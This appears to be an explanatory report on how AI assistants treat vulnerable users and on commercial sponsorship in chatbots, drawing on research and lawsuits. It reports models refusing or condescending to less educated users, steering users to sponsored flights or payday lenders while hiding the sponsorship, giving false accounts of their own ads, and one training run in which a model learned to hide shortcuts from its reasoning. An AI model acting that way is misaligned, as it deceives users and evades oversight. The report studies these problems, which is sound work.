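Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such rise. The researchers classed 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Claude told one user that a question seemed to lie outside "your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead them. It could answer correctly for other people, so refusing only deprived this user of information. This is pathogenic in Rogers and colleagues' sense, because an attempt to protect the user left them worse off.

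Newer models have replaced all three. Few people introduce themselves with a biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that some of the biographies they used were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. But assistants that remember earlier conversations can build a similar description of a user. Wu's team also found that models handled sponsored products differently depending on how rich the user seemed.

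An AI assistant can score well on average while serving a minority of users poorly. If it is right 95% of the time for nine users in ten and 75% of the time for the tenth, its overall accuracy is 93%. In a talk listed by OxTalks (2026), Eugenia Stamboliev asks whether everyone can equally bear the risk of trusting AI, however reliable it is. She argues that AI is trustworthy only if it demonstrably takes on the interests of those it affects, especially vulnerable groups. Her view resembles Hardin's account of trust but focuses on the people whose interests an operator could most easily neglect.

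Developers can work toward equal service without finding out which groups real users belong to. Before release, they can test the assistant with invented users who differ in only one respect, then correct any differences in how it treats them. This avoids much of the need for the assistant to guess a user's education from their spelling, which is stereotyping, or to ask about it, which is prying. A live assistant still has to respond to how someone writes, but it can offer a simpler explanation without judging what sort of person the user is.

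### Notice signs of risk

Some dangers appear only as a conversation develops. A man says that his neighbours are making noise on purpose, and a week later that they have put a device in his wall. He asks the assistant to confirm it. Each sympathetic reply may look harmless, but he may take them together as confirmation from a knowledgeable source. Xu and colleagues recommend acknowledging the fear without elaborating on the belief. The assistant could say that it sounds frightening to feel watched at home, that it has no evidence of a device, and that someone he trusts could come and look.

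*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested each of eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and offered none in 51 of the 128 conversations. The models did worse when the user only hinted at danger. The test doesn't measure how often chatbots cause delusions in real people, and developers have since released many newer models.

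An assistant that watches for distress is also monitoring people at their most private. If it records that someone seems psychotic, the label could affect every later conversation, or leak. Xu and colleagues propose four safeguards:

- The system infers only what it needs for its reply, so it can decline to endorse a persecutory belief without diagnosing psychosis.
- Its assessments expire when the situation does.
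- Users can dispute an assessment and change how the system responds.
- Any intrusion is proportionate to the danger and, where possible, reversible.

These safeguards answer much of the objection, but the second conflicts with their claim that emotional dependence is visible only across many conversations, because a system that forgets everything can't detect it. A compromise would be to let users see and delete what the assistant remembers, and to store what they said instead of a judgement about them. Operators can also reduce the need for detection by designing products that don't, for example, declare love or complain when someone leaves.

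Children are an exception to the argument against group labels. Xu and colleagues think the main danger for children is that thousands of ordinary conversations will shape their idea of a relationship before they can question it. No single message would reveal this danger, so the system needs to know that the user is a child. They would give children more protection, but would not let age alone determine what a user may do.

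Since users can lie about their age, some companies estimate it. OpenAI introduced age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when the user is active and what age they have stated, and it places more restrictions on accounts that seem to belong to minors. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

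Even an accurate system would restrict many adults. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, a system that identifies 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors. A third of the people it restricts would be adults. The operator could catch more minors by lowering the threshold, but this would restrict more adults too. The selfie lets adults contest the result, as the third safeguard requires, but it also requires them to give up some privacy. That may be reasonable if the restrictions are mild and the company deletes the picture. It would be harder to justify if a wrong guess cut someone off from information about their health.

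### Bring in human help

Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every night and has stopped returning his sister's calls. The assistant comforts him well, and he says it's the only one who understands him. Xu and colleagues would want the assistant to stay kind, avoid claiming any special understanding, and turn the conversation towards other people. It might ask what his sister is like and whether he would enjoy hearing from her. In an emergency such as an overdose, it should be blunter, because a soothing conversation can delay the call for an ambulance.

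The evidence on emotional dependence is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to a text or voice chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Xu and colleagues cite research in which students with nobody else to talk to said that a companion chatbot had eased their suicidal thoughts. Cutting such people off to protect them could do serious harm.

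Referrals can be paternalistic too. A woman who has managed chronic pain for 20 years doesn't need a helpline number whenever she mentions a bad day. Some people have already tried the service the assistant suggests, and others have nobody to call. An assistant can also use a referral to avoid a question it could answer, as one model did with the patient in the IatroBench test. So it should offer human help alongside its own, and keep talking if the person declines.

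Contacting someone without the user's consent raises a harder question about privacy. A teenager who mentions self-harm may stop confiding in anyone if the assistant alerts a parent, and the parent may be the cause of the distress. But if nobody finds out, the teenager could die. Under a reasonable policy, the assistant would contact someone only when danger is imminent, tell users in advance that it may do so, and be able to contact someone other than a parent. It will still sometimes mistake a joke or a line from a novel for a threat, so if there is time, a trained person should check before anyone calls the family.

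### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). If that is true, ChatGPT steered some teenagers away from people who could have helped them.

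The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates. Some demands go well beyond protecting vulnerable users and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values.

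OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

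Those figures describe typical teenagers, while the lawsuits concern teenagers who came to harm. If 98 teenagers in 100 used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the other two for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

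## What should an AI system disclose about its goals and who profits?

An assistant could treat the tenant gently and get every charge right, but still not mention that the lender it recommends pays the assistant's operator for each referral. Whether the tenant then has a complaint depends on what an adviser must disclose about its own interests.

### The case for disclosure

A payment changes how much a recommendation is worth as evidence. Suppose four lenders are equally likely to be the cheapest, and an independent assistant names the cheapest one 80% of the time. If it names Lender A, the tenant can be 80% confident that A is cheapest. Now suppose A pays the operator, and half the time the assistant names A whatever the prices are. When this assistant names A, the chance that A is cheapest is only

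0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.625 = 36%

The advice may be identical in both cases, so a tenant who doesn't know about the payment will rely on it too much. If the assistant names one of the other three lenders, the tenant can still be 80% confident. Disclosing which lender pays is therefore much more useful than a general warning that "some partners pay us."

Disclosure also matters for consent. The tenant describes their wages, debts and fears on the understanding that the assistant will use this information to help them. They never agreed to let it use the information to choose a sales pitch. To consent, people need to know what kind of dealing they have entered, but they don't need to know everything about the business. Shoppers can consent to buy from a grocer without knowing the grocer's profit margin, because they know the grocer is selling to them.

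Finally, concealment can be deceptive. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive commercial practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes the FTC's 2015 position that promotional messages people can't identify as advertising are deceptive if people take them to be "independent, impartial, or not from the sponsoring advertiser itself". Wu and colleagues cite a case close to the tenant's, a 2020 FTC complaint against the loan-comparison site LendEDU about rankings that looked objective but depended on what companies paid.

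A car dealer who doesn't mention commission misleads few people, because buyers know that dealers are trying to sell them a car. But an AI assistant that talks like an adviser invites users to assume that it has picked the option it considers best. An operator that profits from this assumption is deceiving them, even if everything the assistant says is true. Users may expect free services to carry advertising, but that expectation doesn't help them work out which of ten answers a sponsor has paid to influence. It may even mislead those who assume that all advertisements are labelled.

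### What there is to disclose

Advertising is only one of the interests that could slant an answer. A full account would cover at least these:

- **Advertising:** which items someone paid to place, and who paid.
- **Commissions:** whether the operator earns money if the user buys something or takes out a loan.
- **The owner's products:** whether the assistant favours what its owner sells, or leaves out rivals.
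- **Incentives to prolong use:** whether the operator earns more when people chat for longer.
- **Operator instructions:** whether the operator has told the assistant to promote, avoid or hide anything.

Incentives to prolong use are hard to disclose usefully. Operators that charge advertisers for each view gain from longer conversations, and those that sell subscriptions gain when people form a habit. Users would learn little from the disclosure "We benefit if you keep talking" because it would be true of nearly every product. They would learn more if the developer disclosed whether it had rewarded the model for prolonging conversations.

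Operator instructions raise a different problem because most of them are irrelevant to users. They may run to many pages on tone, formatting and topics to avoid. A tenant doesn't need to see all this, but would want to know about a single instruction to favour three lenders.

### How specific and how prominent?

In its principles for AI financial products, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports says a company should explain its revenue sources in plain language by the time someone opens an account. When the assistant recommends something, it should also label sponsored options conspicuously and explain what the recommendation is based on, when it might not apply and at least one alternative. A stock phrase such as "this is not investment advice" isn't enough by itself. The assistant should give more detail when the stakes are higher or the step is harder to reverse.

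Two sentences might cover most of this for the tenant: "This lender pays us if you borrow. We compared three lenders and no credit unions, and a credit union near you may be cheaper." Mentioning the credit union is at least as important as disclosing the fee, because a tenant who learns only about the fee has reason to be suspicious but doesn't know where else to go.

Operators have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Rivals could copy their instructions, and fraudsters could exploit any that describe how the assistant detects fraud. A lender may not want competitors to learn what it pays the operator for each customer. These reasons justify keeping details private, but they hardly justify hiding that the operator takes referral fees, since a competing lender could discover that by offering one.

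It is less clear whether the assistant should disclose the amount of the fee. A $120 fee on a $400 loan gives an operator a much stronger reason to push the loan than a $5 fee does. A range such as "over $100" would give the tenant most of the information they need without revealing the contract price. Confidentiality may also justify an assistant in declining to quote its instructions, but not in falsely denying that it has any, because the tenant never agreed to the secrecy and could lose money by believing the denial.

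A label also has to reach the user. Assistants increasingly call outside tools to search or compare prices, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some of these tools include paid items in their results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 6,499 such ads from 226 servers for five kinds of disclosure based on FTC guidance and the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires every ad to show that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five disclosures.

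Such advertising is still rare. Pouryousef and colleagues found signs of it on only 0.57% of the 101,363 servers they could examine. But even when a label is correct, the model reads it as text and may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the label to each item as separate data, so that the app can display it whatever the model writes.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

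Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising "a last resort", according to Marschall (2026) in *Ads in Chats*. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) lists earlier ads in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

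The ads first appeared on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the United States who used the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. By August they had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
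- Ads don't influence answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalised ads and can always choose a version without ads.
- OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust ahead of revenue.

In ChatGPT, labelled ads appear below the answer. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that separate systems run the ads and the chat model, and that advertisers can't alter what ChatGPT writes. The ad system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, may also use past chats and memories. At launch, OpenAI said it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. It now says advertisers' bids also affect which ad appears. Users of the free plan can remove the ads if they accept fewer messages and features.

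If OpenAI keeps to these principles, a lender could buy an ad below the tenant's answer but couldn't pay to appear in the answer itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users can't check this, because they have no access to the data or methods that shape the answers. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, with more money to spend than the user. These are good reasons to want outside checks, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI has biased any answers.

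OpenAI has loosened its rules on where ads may appear. In January it said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It published formal policies in March, and in April it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, though it still barred them from sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version dated 20 November, allows advertisers in the United States to promote products and services including health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, if OpenAI approves them case by case.

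The current policy rules out ads in conversations that reveal housing instability, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship. A tenant who writes that they are about to lose their home should see none. But a passing reference to such problems doesn't necessarily make a conversation ineligible, so a tenant who asks only where to borrow $400 by Friday, which reveals very little, might see a personal-loan ad. The policy doesn't mention payday loans by name, so it's unclear whether a payday lender could be approved.

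The same policy bans ads for debt settlement and debt assistance, and ads from government bodies, including information about public services. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since debt settlement attracts scams. But a lender can bid for the space under the tenant's answer while a city's rent-relief office can't, so the tenant will hear about rent relief only if ChatGPT mentions it in the answer. Since September, OpenAI has also reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position, and users can't tell from ad labels which ads it has refused.

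*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, examines who sees ads on ChatGPT. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes their study, which they carried out with Ro Encarnación. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted consumer goods.

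Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to receive ads. Each extra $1,000 of household income lowered the odds of seeing one by about 2%, so an extra $20,000 lowered them by roughly a third (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The researchers found no significant difference by race, but they had too few accounts to rule one out. They couldn't explain the income gap, and it doesn't show that anyone targets the poor. It might come from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or what the simulated users talked about. The gap may be wider among real users, because people who can afford the more expensive plans see no ads.

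### When the sponsor is in the instructions

ChatGPT's ads sit outside the answer. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when an operator tells the model itself about its sponsors. They based their tests on Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they have reason to believe (quality), give as much information as people need (quantity), stay relevant (relevance) and be clear (manner). An assistant with a sponsor has a reason to break each of them:

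| Situation | What serves the company | Maxims broken |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommend the sponsored one | Relevance |
| The user asks to buy from a seller that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor's product | Relevance |
| The user asks about a sponsored product and a rival | Lie or use flowery language | Quality, manner |
| The user might be wary of a sponsored product | Hide the sponsorship | Quantity, manner |
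| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hide the flaw | Quantity, manner |
| The model could do the task itself | Recommend a paid service | Manner |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway | Relevance |

Several of these also resemble practices that the FTC has challenged, such as false claims, hidden fees and rankings that depend on undisclosed payments.

The main experiment covered 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant and chose between two flights, one of which cost about twice as much and earned the operator a commission. The instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't require it. Details in the user's message suggested that the user was either well off or poor. The researchers ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user 100 times.

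Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. On average, models recommended it to richer users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. A rich person who wants the cheaper of two similar flights therefore gets worse advice because of a guess about their income, and has no way of knowing it. The difference may still look considerate, since the extra cost would hurt a poorer person more.

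In a follow-up, the researchers stated the user's wealth and the commission rate. They modelled the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁)

where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general leaning towards sponsors is α, while β measures its response to the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and γ its response to the commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. When users could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When users could afford neither, the figure was 31.5%.

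In the next experiment, users asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and they often didn't mention the sponsorship. The table gives results for five of the stronger models, averaged across types of user and reasoning settings:

| Model | Recommended the expensive flight (first experiment) | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Hid the sponsorship when doing so |
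|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% |

On average, models hid prices 21% of the time and sponsorship 65% of the time. A user would notice a missing price but has no reason to notice that commissions weren't mentioned.

The last experiments tested whether models would recommend unnecessary or harmful services. Every model tried to solve users' maths problems, but some also recommended a sponsored study service. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies, while the GPT models never did. When users in financial trouble asked for advice, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsoring payday lenders at most 1% of the time. Every other model in the test did so over 60% of the time. Yet Claude hid sponsorship more often than any other model in the table.

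The researchers also instructed models to consider only the customer's interests. Many then recommended sponsors less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended them more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Publishing that instruction would have misled users of those two models about how the assistant behaved. Disclosing a model's instructions therefore doesn't remove the need to test how it responds to them.

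The figures in the table are more useful as evidence of what could happen when a travel site or a lender writes commercial instructions for a general-purpose model and doesn't check the results. They don't describe today's assistants, because newer models have replaced the ones in the table. They also don't describe ChatGPT's advertising, because OpenAI says it keeps ads away from the model.

### Asking for a comparison

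Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiments with their ten open models and two older OpenAI models and got the same main result. The open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. One OpenAI model, tested with the user's wealth fixed at $5,000, recommended it 71% of the time whether the commission was 1% or 20%.

The figures for hidden sponsorship are less certain because another AI model judged each reply. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, one found hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and the other two in about a third. The rates for Claude and GPT-5.1 might therefore be quite different with another judge.

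The researchers also tried short requests that a user could add to the question. The most effective asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The table may not have mattered much, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the open models' rate to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1%, so users seem to do better by stating exactly what they want than by asking for impartiality.

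The tenant could ask for a table of total repayment costs. But the models in the experiment were given both flights, while a lending assistant might only have information about lenders that pay. Its table would then be accurate but omit the credit union. Maier and colleagues didn't try these requests in the payday-loan test, and they doubt that someone in financial distress can shop around. People are more likely to ask for a comparison if they know a sponsor is involved, though labels may not change what people do.

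### Can users believe a model's account of its goals?

The tenant could ask the assistant whether anyone pays for its recommendations. The assistant can repeat an instruction about sponsors if it has one and the operator hasn't told it to keep quiet, but it can't report a contract that appears nowhere in its instructions or training data. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter asked ChatGPT during the launch of its ads why none had appeared. ChatGPT replied that ads were showing only on mobile devices and produced a chart to explain this, but OpenAI said it was untrue. By default, ChatGPT can't see the ads beneath its answers, although users can choose to share one with it.

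Goals that come from training are harder to report. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a conversation ends in a purchase. The model may learn to steer people towards buying even though none of its instructions mention this. If someone asks, it may falsely describe itself as impartial without lying, because it learned in training to describe assistants that way.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may reveal sponsorship that the reply omits. In an early run of their replication, Maier and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the reply. The judge counted sponsors mentioned only in the reasoning as disclosed, and so reported hidden sponsorship in just 3% of cases.

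But training can make written reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

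That was a single training run unrelated to advertising, but an operator could easily make the same mistake. If its assistant kept writing "I should favour the sponsor", the operator might penalise such remarks and end up with an assistant that favours the sponsor without mentioning it. Rewarding the assistant for saying it is independent could fail similarly, since it can learn to say so without changing what it recommends.

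Testing what an assistant does is more reliable than asking it about its motives. An operator can run the same questions with and without the line about sponsors. If the assistant recommends a particular lender in 12 of 100 conversations without the line and in 41 with it, the sponsorship accounts for about 29 percentage points. A bias from training is harder to isolate because there is no line to remove. A tester could still compare the assistant's recommendations with the cheapest suitable loans and see whether its mistakes tend to favour companies that pay. The tenant can't do any of this before Friday, and an outside researcher couldn't do all of it without the operator's list of paying companies.

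## Does disclosing a commercial interest protect the user?

A tenant who learns that a lender pays for referrals has good reason to be wary of the recommendation, but may still not get a better loan. In several experiments on human advice, conducted long before chatbots carried advertising, people did worse when they knew about an adviser's conflict of interest than when they didn't.

### Human advisers

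Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full. The 147 students were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for closer estimates. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. One group of estimators with conflicted advisers saw this conflict disclosed in large bold type under the advice.

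| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Their advice exceeded their own private estimates by an average of $3.32 without disclosure and $7.10 with it. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice more, typically by about $2.50, but the advice had risen by $4.

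With disclosure, the average estimate almost matched the jars' true average of $18.16. This was partly luck, because students tended to underestimate the jars' value and the exaggerated advice raised their estimates. But individual estimates varied more, so the typical error grew by a statistically significant amount. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for significance.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, used a more realistic task that avoided the problem with the jars. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, keeping the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, conflicted advisers suggested $236,000, and conflicted advisers who had to disclose suggested $255,000. Estimators again earned less with disclosure.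 A later repeat of this experiment also found more biased advice with disclosure, but little sign that estimates became less accurate. When the two experiments were combined, estimators still earned less with disclosure.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosure seems to make some advisers feel entitled to mislead because they have warned the client. Psychologists call this moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a test in which participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice. The evidence for this is more mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down so that clients wouldn't dismiss it.

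Clients discount biased advice too little. Even people who know that someone wants to mislead them have to work out by how much. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, and others that it was random. No version of the warning significantly reduced the figure's influence.

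Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would get a draw of their own only if the client picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of clients complied without disclosure and 81% with it. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser. They also felt more uncomfortable about refusing, since a refusal could now look like an accusation of dishonesty.

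These mechanisms probably don't apply equally to chatbots. A tenant can give too much weight to a chatbot's suggestion as easily as to a person's. But users can reject a chatbot's advice without insulting anyone, so they should feel less pressure to comply, except perhaps those who treat the assistant as a friend. Moral licensing could still affect the operator's staff, who might write more aggressive sales instructions once a label discloses the commercial interest.

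### When disclosure helps

In some experiments, disclosure reduced bias when clients received feedback on earlier advice, when they could punish bad advisers, or when advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made deliberate lies unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback often revealed that their advice had fallen outside it. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually has some medical reason and may sincerely believe in it. The patient, and often the doctor too, then can't tell bias from honest judgement.

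A single recommendation from an AI assistant is as hard to judge for bias as one from a doctor. But someone with access to the system can rerun the same conversation without the sponsor, which nobody can do with a doctor. Penalties for biased advice might therefore work better for AI companies than Cain and Banker expect them to for human advisers.

Competition might also discourage biased advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition would protect users only if they could find out which assistants had given bad advice.

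Disclosure helps most clearly when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. The advisers then gave advice on that number to people who could see only nine of the dots. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure made their advice more biased, as before. They overstated the number by 92 on average with disclosure and by 29 without it.

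In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn money for accurate estimates or a larger sum for estimates that were far too high, which created a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of clients who came within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons. In a third experiment, some advisers could choose whether to disclose, and their clients were told if they declined. Of these advisers, 23% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and 39% without disclosure.

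How clients learn of an adviser's conflict and make their choice can also help protect them. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people were less likely to follow bad advice if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, made their choice out of the adviser's sight, or had time to think. A second opinion from an unbiased adviser also helped, but only if clients received both opinions at once, they knew which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A tenant alone with a chatbot already chooses in private and may have a day or two to think, but is unlikely to have a second opinion.

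### The book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure with chatbots. Their 2,012 participants, all e-book readers living in the United States, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and chose one to receive. Software picked a fifth of the books they saw at random and treated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

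- search placement, in which an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first
- chat placement, in which a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally
- open persuasion, in which the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books, and no label appeared
- labelled persuasion, in which the chatbot had the same aim, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book
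- concealed persuasion, in which the chatbot's instructions also told it to hide what it was doing

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants could also give up their book for $1 in cash. They made this choice twice, before and after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

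| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book, before | Kept the book, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

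People choosing at random would have picked sponsored books about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade.

The warning and label lowered that rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant but doesn't rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, and Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of about 10 points. They also tested labelled persuasion in a separate study, about three weeks after open persuasion. That study started on the day OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT, so public awareness of chatbot advertising may have differed slightly.

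In the experiment, the warning and label didn't cancel out the persuasion. People who saw both still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than people in the chat placement group, with an interval from 19.5 to 37.8 points. This fits the investment-chatbot experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which learning about a bank's interest didn't make the chatbot less persuasive.

Three in five people in the labelled group said they had noticed no bias, even though they had read a warning and been shown the labels. Some may have overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them without concluding that the chatbot was biased, which is what the question asked about. Salvi and colleagues favour this second explanation. People may take a label as a fact about the book rather than a reason to doubt what the chatbot tells them about it.

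Labels may also achieve so little because the chatbots did more than praise sponsored books. They added caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. These two practices predicted sponsored choices more strongly than praise did, although this is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control when the models used them. A label on the sponsored book doesn't alert anyone to a slanted description of its rivals. In the tenant's case, the payday loan might be labelled while the assistant says that credit unions "can be slow and have strict requirements". Models in the labelled group also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

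### Did people regret their choices?

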